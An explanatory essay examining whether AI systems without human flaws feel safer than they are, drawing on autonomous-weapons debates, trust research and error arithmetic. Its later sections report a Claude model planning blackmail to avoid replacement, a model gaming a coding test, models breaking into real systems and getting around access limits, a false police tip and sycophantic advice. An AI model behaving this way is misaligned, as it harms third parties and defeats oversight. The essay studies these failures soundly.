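# Do AI systems without human flaws feel safer than they are?

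## The argument and what it would take for it to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now share or take over work that people used to do unaided, such as driving, reading medical images and picking out military targets. Anyone deciding whether to use such a system needs some idea of how often it goes wrong, and one way to get it is to compare the system with a person in the same job. Machines don't get tired, lose their tempers or drink, but they also fail in ways that people rarely or never do, and most users have little experience of those failures. So AI systems might feel safer than they are. Psychologists and engineers have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly under the heading of trust in automation, and their evidence is mixed.

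A dermatologist who reads photographs of moles may miss a melanoma at the end of a twelve-hour shift that she would have caught in the morning. Her colleagues know this from their own experience and can plan for it. They would not think to plan for her changing a diagnosis because somebody turned the photograph slightly.

An image classifier in the same job does not tire. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with one in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Given a melanoma and a harmless mole from its test images, the classifier scores the melanoma as more dangerous about 95 times in 100. The researchers told one group of participants that its prediction may change sharply if a photograph of the same mole is rotated a little, blurred, or made brighter or darker.

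Call the dermatologist's miss a *removed failure*: a person would make it, for instance from fatigue or anger, and the machine would not. The classifier's changed reading of a tilted photograph is an *added failure*, one that a person in the same job would rarely or never make. With those two terms, the argument that AI systems feel safer than they are runs as follows:

1. The machine lacks certain human failures.
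2. People take that lack as a sign that the machine is safe.
3. People undercount the failures that the machine adds.
4. So the risk people perceive falls below the actual risk.

Testing the AI system can settle step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about psychology, so testing them requires studying what people infer, not collecting engineering data. For example, people might take a lack of emotion as a sign of rationality, and rationality as a sign of safety. Step 4 doesn't quite follow from the others, although it appears to, and a little arithmetic shows why.

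### From "no anger" to "safer"

The most familiar version of the argument is that drinking causes crashes and a self-driving car cannot drink, so the car must be the safer driver. Testing that conclusion takes evidence, such as crash records from robotaxis, as well as reasoning. The version about courts compares a tired judge, who may rule differently at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning, with a scoring program that applies the same rule at any hour.

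Governments also make the argument about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of states' views, lists avoiding errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state among the possible benefits. Russia's reply says it is "commonly known" that such weapons can outperform a human operator and make errors less likely, but gives no error rates to support the claim. Russia also included operators' moral, religious or ethical beliefs among the sources of harm that the weapons would reduce.

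The fullest statement of the case is Ronald Arkin's 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin, then director of the mobile robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it cannot identify a target, where a frightened soldier would shoot first. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expected robots to have better sensors and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could, and he suggested that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their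 abuses.

His evidence on human soldiers came from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, either by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

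These figures are grim, and they support step 1, that there are many human failures for a machine to remove. They don't show how many of those failures anger causes, since the survey also linked mistreatment to heavy combat and mental health problems, which may well go together with anger. They also contain nothing about machines. Arkin knew this, and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. He listed the software needed to tell combatants from noncombatants among its unsolved problems. That problem is especially important because a robot soldier's added failures would come from mistakes about who is a combatant.

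He did move too fast in one place, when he listed a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war, from genocidal thinking and revenge to recklessness and accident, and remarked that such forms of thinking are alien to AI. That is fair about revenge, but an accident is not a form of thinking. A robot that mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle will shoot the farmer without being reckless. Removing a human motive for some harm does not remove the other causes of the same harm.

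Still, Arkin expected robots only to be more ethical than soldiers, not perfectly ethical, and only if the open problems were solved. In a later piece he narrowed the claim further. He said he was not in favour of autonomous weapons and would confine them to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, where a machine needs to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers prepared it for. He considered them at all because he found the present toll on civilians "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Restricting the mission is a sensible way to limit added failures. The simpler argument that machines are safer because they don't get angry or tired leaves out all these conditions.

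### The reply from Heyns and Human Rights Watch

People who make the main reply accept step 1 almost entirely. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, granted in a 2013 report that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape. He objected that robots would also lack compassion and intuition, which sometimes keep people alive. He argued that if a military holds its machines to the minimum standard for soldiers, it gives up the soldiers who would have done better.

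The advocacy group Human Rights Watch had made the point at more length a few months earlier in its *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report concedes that freedom from fear and rage has "some merit", then describes two imagined scenes. In one, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier sees a mother and her children at play, but a machine might register one person running at it and two armed individuals. In the other, a child points a real gun. Shooting may be lawful, but a soldier who thinks of his own children might hold fire and look for another option.

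Firing on the mother or her children is an error by anyone's standard, so it belongs among the added failures. Shooting the armed child might not count as an error, and a tally of errors would then miss what has been lost. Russia's reply and Human Rights Watch's report disagree about this kind of case. Russia listed operators' moral beliefs among the things that go wrong, while Human Rights Watch considers a soldier's moral feeling one of the best safeguards civilians have. The number of failures a machine "removes" depends partly on which of them is right.

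Heyns also described the new errors that autonomous weapons could make. He doubted that their sensors were good enough or that they could understand context, and he thought they would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Enemies could hack or deceive them. He wrote that autonomous systems can be "brittle" and that even an unlikely error can be catastrophic. But he noted that people also attack on a flawed understanding of the situation. A soldier unsure whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. He thought a weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might satisfy the laws of war, but one that must distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

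None of this comes from measurements. The toy guns are a thought experiment, and Human Rights Watch relied on philosophers and roboticists for its claim that only something with emotions can work out what people intend. The reply does establish that a list of the human failures a machine lacks cannot, by itself, show that the machine is safer.

A case from Afghanistan shows why it is hard to count the failures that removing human flaws would prevent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight that lasted twenty-seven. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos was exhausted, but he does not blame exhaustion for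 the error. Every input he had pointed the same way, and a rested officer or a machine might have made the same decision from the same reports. He thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions could have helped, but he still wants a person to decide. Only errors that tiredness or anger *caused* should count as removed, and these are fewer than the errors that tired or angry people make.

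The weapons debate also supplies little evidence for steps 2 and 3. Heyns warned of "misplaced trust" in robots, but he traced it to popular culture, which gives them human-like attributes. On his account, people overrate the machine because it seems to share human abilities, which is nearly the opposite of step 2, where they overrate it because it lacks human faults. He also warned of a "false sense of security", by which he meant that a state able to eliminate troublemakers at the press of a button might neglect the causes of a conflict.

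The argument has not clearly persuaded the public. In a survey that Arkin helped run, and that Human Rights Watch cites, more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, though Arkin considered the sample suitable only for description. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of research in psychology and neighbouring fields, reports that people strongly distrust and disapprove of autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, by September 2026, a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

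However, someone can think an armed robot extremely accurate and still find it abhorrent, so disapproval does not show how risky they perceive it to be. Heyns held that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can make up for it. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow followed two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics, then defended a prohibition on moral grounds of this kind, though he conceded that these grounds have weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed.

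### Risk, trust and reliance

*Actual risk* is how often a system fails in a given use, weighted by how bad the failures are. *Perceived risk* is how often and how badly a person believes the system fails in that use. Both definitions specify a use because the same weapon can carry a low actual risk on one battlefield and a high one on another, as in Heyns's example.

*Trust* is the expectation that a system will perform well. A common definition, which Everett and colleagues quote, adds that the person must be in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, because trust isn't needed when nothing can go wrong. *Reliance* is acting on that expectation, such as by accepting the system's output or leaving its work unchecked. *Over-reliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, or skipping a check that was warranted. Trust and reliance often differ, so a survey of trust is a poor guide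 to how much checking people do. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their own judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. They also describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it.

Trust can also be a poor guide to perceived risk, since it responds both to how well a system performs and to whether the system seems ethical. The people in these studies may not separate such judgements anyway. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 participants to rate, for each mole, their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and found that participants had trouble distinguishing the three.

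*Calibration* is the match between people's trust in or reliance on a system and how well it performs. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) uses the standard terms for the two kinds of mismatch. Overtrust is placing unwarranted confidence in a system, and undertrust is rejecting a system that is in fact safe. The paper says that public confidence in a technology has rarely matched its actual safety, so a mismatch in the case of AI would not be unusual. The open questions are whether people overtrust or undertrust AI, and whether its lack of human flaws contributes to any mismatch.

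### Three claims and some arithmetic

People who argue about this tend to run together three claims: that a system is safer than a human, that it feels safer than a human, and that it feels safer than it is. All three can be true at once, and any of them can be true without the others. An illustration with invented numbers shows how. (It is a way to keep the claims apart, and not an empirical model of how anyone thinks.)

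Suppose a person makes H = 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and R = 60 of them come from fatigue or anger. A machine that takes over the job makes none of those 60, still makes the other 40, and adds N = 30 that the person would not have made. Its actual total is H − R + N = 70 errors.

Now suppose an observer knows the human record and forms an impression of the machine from it. Let *a* be the credit the observer gives for removed failures, where 1 is full credit and 0 is none. Let *b* be the weight given to added failures, where 1 is the correct weight, 0 means that the observer overlooks them and 2 means that the observer counts each one twice. The number of errors the observer expects is

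H − aR + bN.

| Credit for removed failures (a) | Weight on added failures (b) | Errors expected | Actual errors | How the machine feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 70 | Safer than it is |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 70 | More dangerous than it is |
| 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 70 | As safe as it is |

If people give the machine full credit for the human failures it removes and completely neglect the failures it adds, all three claims hold. The machine is safer than the person (70 against 100), it feels safer than the person (40 against 100), and it feels safer than it is (40 against 70). So people can be overconfident in a system that really does beat humans, although this is often denied. Showing that they are overconfident also does not show that they would be better off with the human.

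The machine feels too safe whenever the expected number is below the actual one:

H − aR + bN < H − R + N

Take H from both sides, then collect the removed failures on the left and the added ones on the right:

(1 − a)R < (1 − b)N

The left side is the number of removed failures that the observer doesn't credit, and the right side is the number of added failures that the observer leaves out. The machine feels safer than it is when the right side is larger.

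Steps 2 and 3 are not enough to establish step 4. Step 2, that people take the missing human failures as a sign of safety, means only that *a* is above zero, and step 3, that they undercount the added failures, means that *b* is below 1. An observer with a = 0.4 and b = 0 meets both conditions but expects 76 errors where there are 70. With these values of R and N, an observer who gives half credit or less for the missing failures cannot overestimate the machine's safety, even if they overlook every added failure. If N rises to 60, anyone who overlooks the added failures and gives any credit at all will expect too few errors. The argument therefore needs either generous credit or a machine that adds many failures relative to those it removes. An experiment that shows only that people neglect added failures establishes half of what is required.

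Fear of a machine doesn't refute the argument either. If N is 100, the machine makes 140 errors, more than the person. An observer with a = 1 and b = 0.8 expects 120. This observer thinks the machine is more dangerous than a human and would say so in a poll, but still underestimates how many errors it makes.

The illustration treats all errors as equally bad, but actual risk also depends on how severe they are. If each of the 30 added errors did three times the harm of an ordinary one, the machine would make fewer errors than the person but do more damage, 130 units against 100. The illustration also assumes that the observer knows how many errors people make. Someone who believes that people make only 80 errors starts 20 too low, and will carry that mistake into any estimate of the machine based on that number.

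Comparing only totals makes the last row of the table look better than it is. That observer expects 70 errors and the machine makes 70, so the overall calibration is perfect. But the observer expects 30 of them to come from fatigue or anger, and the machine makes none of those. Instead, it makes 30 errors the observer has never thought of. If this observer were in charge of the mole classifier, they would double-check its readings at the end of a night shift, though nothing about it has changed, and accept its reading of a tilted photograph without checking.

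## How machine failures differ from human ones

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people have become good at catching human error but will need different methods for AI. They note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Bookkeepers enter every sum twice, and appeal courts review the work of trial judges. Schneier works on computer security, and Sanders is a data scientist. They write mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

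Schneier and Sanders think AI mistakes stand out more for their "weirdness" than for their frequency or harm. People tend to go wrong at the edges of what they know. Their errors come in clusters, get worse with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance, as when someone who is bad at calculus answers a calculus question with "I don't know." Schneier and Sanders say a language model's errors come at seemingly random times, are spread fairly evenly over all topics, and sound as confident as its correct answers. A model that handles profit margins well might still make a basic mistake about what money is.

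### Where the errors fall

The claim that errors are spread evenly has not held up well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to language models. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took a person less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but the pattern shows that errors cluster on work that takes people a long time, which is partly where a person would expect them.

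Other errors cluster in ways that a user can't see. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues studied facts with no pattern behind them, such as strangers' birthdays. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

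These errors aren't random, but they look random to nearly everyone, because few people know what the training text contained. Models also fail on some tasks that people find easy. So Schneier and Sanders were wrong about how evenly the errors are distributed, but closer to right about users' experience, since few users can see the pattern and use it to judge when to check an answer.

Kalai and colleagues note that most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who pick the highest-scoring model favour one that guesses. A person taking that kind of test would guess too. But at work, a junior dermatologist who guesses risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, and so has a good reason to ask a colleague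 instead.

### Whether the errors repeat

An image classifier normally gives the same photograph the same score every time, so if it misreads a tilted picture, running it again won't help. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, though Schneier and Sanders note that pollsters have long known the same is true of people.

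Because a machine doesn't get impatient, they suggest asking it the same question many times, in slightly different ways, and combining the answers. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right on 70% of attempts, each independent of the others. A majority vote over five attempts is then right about 84% of the time. But if the model is right on only 30% of attempts, the same vote is right about 16% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives more often, so it reduces scattered errors but makes systematic ones more likely. Five matching answers may also persuade a user who would have doubted one.

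*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured how much of models' error was systematic and how much was scatter, or variation between runs, by running models repeatedly on the same problems. The longer the models spent reasoning and taking actions, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter.

Some serious failures do recur. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed records of cybersecurity exercises and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The company later recreated similar scenarios. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the rate of severely harmful actions in these replications was 82%, falling to about 31–33% with newer models.

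Those rates are alarming, but being able to measure them is an advantage. No hospital can put a surgeon back in the same situation a hundred times to see how often she makes the same mistake, whereas engineers can replay the situation, change the model and measure again. A hospital also has to retrain its doctors one by one, while a correction can reach every copy of a model at once, though unfortunately so can a flaw.

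### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 people do the same job, and each fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most days have between 7 and 13 failures, and fewer than one day in 500 has more than 20.

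If 1,000 copies of one system replaced the people, and all the copies shared a flaw triggered on 1% of days, the average would still be 10 failures a day. But nothing would go wrong on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 copies would fail on the remaining day. This is *correlated failure*, in which many copies fail at the same time, or in the same way, because they share a flaw.

Real workforces and real systems fall between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of operators, *p* the chance that each one fails on a given day, and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two of them, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. The standard deviation is then

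√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

| Correlation between any two operators (ρ) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 between operators more than triples the spread, though nobody would notice it by watching two of them. Human failures are correlated too, because people learn from the same textbooks, catch the same flu and want the same week off.

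The copies are much harder to supervise than the average suggests. Suppose a team of supervisors can fix 20 failures a day. It would fix almost all of the independent people's failures, but with the copies it would have nothing to do for 99 days and then face 1,000 failures in one day, of which it could fix only 20.

The copies are also easier to overrate. A manager who tries out the human workforce for 30 days will see about 300 failures. With the copies, the manager has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of seeing none, even though they fail exactly as often as the people do. That experience is enough to make the system feel safer than it is, even to a manager who doesn't think machines are tireless or objective. This kind of overconfidence therefore doesn't depend on step 2 of the argument.

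Copies of a system all fail on the same day only if the trigger reaches all of them that day. Tilted photographs of moles would arrive at different clinics at different times, so the classifier would make the same kind of error at each clinic, but the errors would be scattered through the year. But if a phone update started saving every picture at a slight angle, all the clinics would have trouble in the same week.

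Anthropic's products have had shared failures, some hard to notice and some obvious. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a bug that lowered the quality of some answers from two Claude models between 26 August and 5 September 2025. A user who got a poor answer during that period had little reason to suspect that strangers were getting them too. On 23 February 2026, a different fault affected five services at once, including the one for governments. Anthropic's incident log, *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), covers just under two hours from first notice to all-clear. That fault was in the service, and people notice sooner when a service stops working than when it works a little worse.

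Using models from several companies should reduce shared errors, but by less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from three wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since writers of multiple-choice tests deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and human candidates fall for the same ones.

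The safeguards that Schneier and Sanders list differ in how much they depend on the cause of an error. Counting the instruments after an operation works regardless of who left one inside the patient or why. Double-entry bookkeeping relies partly on a clerk not making matching mistakes in both entries. If one model writes both entries, or a second model with the same weaknesses checks them, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research on people working with AI, describes a further problem with chains of AI agents, which are systems that take actions in several steps. One agent's output often becomes the next one's input, so an early mistake can grow as it passes down the chain, and its source becomes difficult to trace.

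Rotating the dealers has some use with language models, although it looks like the least useful precaution for a machine because the replacement would be an identical copy.

### Something like anger and something like fatigue

The mole classifier has no moods. It is less clear whether language models do, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people acting out of fear, spite and exhaustion.

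For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt particular emotions. The team then ran the stories back through the model and found a characteristic pattern of activity inside it for each emotion. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, a pattern the team labelled "desperation" rose under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. In one test, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from messages that the company would soon replace it and that the chief technology officer was having an affair, and it drafted a plan to blackmail him. In another test, the model used a workaround to pass a coding task.

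The researchers also strengthened the pattern artificially, and the bad behaviour became more common, which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause it. They did not claim that the model feels anything, but that hardly matters for step 1 of the argument. People worry about an angry soldier because pressure puts him in a state that makes him behave worse, and at least one language model has a state that fits this description.

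A soldier's anger may last for weeks after a friend's death, whereas a model's pattern of desperation depends on the text of the current conversation and is absent when a new one starts. Engineers can also turn the pattern down, which no officer can do to a soldier's anger. But the pattern can be harder to notice. Angry soldiers often look angry, while a model in which researchers had turned up desperation sometimes cheated even though its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

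Anthropic has found other flaws that sound human. After its models broke into real systems, apparently mistaking real companies for part of a simulated exercise, it named two recurring problems. These were "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence selectively so that it can keep working, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm while single-mindedly pursuing a task. In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic described editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Another model recognised a real company's name and treated the target as off limits.

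Biased reasoning in a language model looks very much like "scenario fulfilment", a habit of human soldiers that Arkin hoped robot soldiers need not share. This doesn't refute Arkin, who was writing about robots that engineers would design for the purpose, not language models. But it does show that we can't assume a system lacks the flaw just because it is a computer.

Models also have a rough counterpart to fatigue, in that they can become less accurate as a text gets longer. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid a fact in texts of different lengths and asked models a question that shared few words with it, so they couldn't find it by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly when the text was short and 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the other models did much worse. Schneier and Sanders write that some models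 also remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and that more training on long texts reduces this weakness.

A tired person reading a long report gets distracted, but a language model can do worse on long inputs even with almost nothing to distract it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues replaced irrelevant text in the input with blank space, and performance still fell as the input grew. The decline therefore depends on length itself, not on hours worked or boredom, so a model can answer short questions all night without getting worse and then do badly on one very long document.

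Starting a new conversation removes the problem at once, as long as the model doesn't need the earlier text. Replacing a model deep in a long conversation with an identical copy that starts afresh can therefore improve the work. However, a supervisor would need to know when to make the switch, and the time elapsed would not help them decide.

A language model therefore avoids fewer failures than one would expect from a list of the human traits it lacks. The argument's first step is most likely to hold for narrow systems such as the classifier.

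### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model came up with example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information. The model filled in the form but left the spaces for a name and contact details empty. It began its message with "I may have information regarding this case" and then claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site had no description of the killer.

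People who send the police false tips usually have a reason, such as a grudge, a reward or a wish for attention, and the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Neither the motives nor the deterrent seems to apply to Claude's false report. Anthropic said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it added that its view might change with further analysis.

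Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A person hired to do the same job would probably not have needed a rule against that, because the page was about a real killing. Whoever wrote the model's instructions had to foresee this failure, which is easy to miss.

The tip was one of several incidents the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, obtaining data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction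 when it can't complete a task. In one case, a model couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. A human scientist would more likely have emailed the university. But persistence doesn't explain the murder tip, because nothing was blocking the model.

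The tip went to spam and never reached the centre where the police vet such information. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether a fuller message, with a name and a telephone number, would have got through. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and alerted the department on 7 October. The police had not known about it and called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and Anthropic was also unaware of the submission for the first 72.

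Anthropic said the incidents it had found had "minimal real-world impact", and police in Philadelphia found no breach of their systems. The company shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. A failure rate can't be calculated from a single tip, since it depends on how many other pages the model handled without trouble. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

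### What happened in the cockpit

Long before language models, engineers automated aircraft and factories in the hope of removing human error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation doesn't simply eliminate errors. Designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes go into the machine. Designers also automate only the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.

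People are bad at both monitoring automated systems and taking over from them. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because the machine is most likely to need help when the situation is unusual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely get to practise. In her account, a machine that doesn't get tired still depends on a supervisor who does, so some of the human failures it removed return in the supervision.

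*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), which drew heavily on research with airline pilots, describes how automation changed the work left to the pilots. Designers had often assumed that a machine could take over one task and leave the rest of the work as it was. But pilots now had to keep track of which mode the automation was in, and these modes made a new kind of mistake possible, in which a pilot who lost track gave an instruction that was right for one mode but wrong for the current one.

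Confusion about which mode the autopilot was in may have caused an Airbus A320 to hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots used the same knob to set either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators could not settle the cause, but a leading explanation is that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was roughly four times as steep.

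If that is what happened, it is hard to say whose failure it was. A pilot turned the knob, so the crash might count as human error, although the error could not have occurred without the automation. A tally of the machine's own mistakes would omit the crash and so undercount the failures that automation adds.

Cockpit automation introduced new kinds of error, but it has not made flying more dangerous overall. Fatal accidents per flight fell substantially over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, though better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed.

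Ahmed and colleagues describe much the same problems with current AI in hospitals, newsrooms and offices. Jobs that consist of watching a system and clicking a button encourage complacency, and people who hand over complex work for long enough lose some of their ability to do it. A dermatologist who spends her days approving a classifier's readings will examine fewer moles unaided. After a few years, she may be less likely to notice when it misreads a tilted photograph than she was when she started using it.

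## Taking the absence of emotion as a sign of rationality

In step 2 of the argument, people who believe a machine has no feelings seem to conclude that it is rational, and therefore that it is reliable. Neither conclusion necessarily follows from the belief before it.

A system can lack emotions without being rational, as a roulette wheel does. A language model that never loses its temper can still be biased. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, often with advice from a language model. The model gave significantly more arguments for a participant's first inclination in 23 of the thirty tasks, and significantly more against it in only one. Even a rational system can be unreliable. A navigation program can calculate the shortest route correctly and still send a driver to a closed bridge because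 its map is out of date.

### Do people think machines are rational?

People see AI as deciding mostly by reason, at least when a researcher asks them about AI in general. For *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin asked 100 people how either a typical AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). AI scored 8.35 and a typical person 4.33, slightly on the feeling side of the midpoint.

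On a single scale, people can't rate something as more rational without also rating it as less emotional, so the researchers asked another 101 people to rate reason and feeling separately. They subtracted the reason rating from the feeling rating to get a score from −8 (all reason) to 8 (all feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and humans 1.68. The belief is evidently strong, although participants asked about a "typical" AI could have pictured anything from a chatbot to a film robot.

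People can be wrong about a machine's rationality without ever finding out. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be around 50, so a good guess is around 33. But a player who expects the others to work that out should guess about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, which perfectly rational players would pick if they expected each other to be perfectly rational too.

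When playing against two other students, 4.2% of participants chose zero, compared with 15.3% (eleven students) when playing against ChatGPT and Claude. Six of the eleven explained that they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero. Both chatbots had picked 50, though they were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and current models would probably do better. The students who chose zero still won, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Everyone had played against people first, so practice may explain some of the increase.

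### An offer of ten cents

The Dublin researchers also used the ultimatum game to test whether the belief changes how people treat an AI. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case neither player gets anything. In a single round, refusing can't lead to a better offer later, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any amount above zero. But people often refuse offers well below half.

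The researchers told participants they would split a dollar with either another participant or a recently developed AI. In fact, every participant was a responder and saw the same offer of 10 cents for them and 90 for the proposer. Of the 626 people analyzed, 37.5% of those who thought the offer came from a person accepted it, compared with 49.2% of those who thought it came from an AI. Participants then rated how much the proposer had relied on reason and on feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptance.

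The game measures how readily people accept unfair treatment, which is very different from how safe they think a machine is. Participants knew exactly what each choice would pay, so they had no reason to worry about failure. A rational proposer in this game tries to keep 90 cents. The researchers point out that in a game that rewards cooperation, the same belief might lead people to expect betrayal and therefore trust an AI *less*.

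They also admit that other explanations are possible. Participants would have less reason to punish an AI by refusing its offer if they didn't expect it to follow norms of fairness or didn't hold it morally responsible. They might have reacted the same way to a human described as highly intelligent or unable to feel emotion. Someone can also refuse without emotion, as a deliberate way to enforce a norm. Because participants rated the proposer after choosing, those who took the ten cents may have decided afterwards that the offer was a reasoned one.

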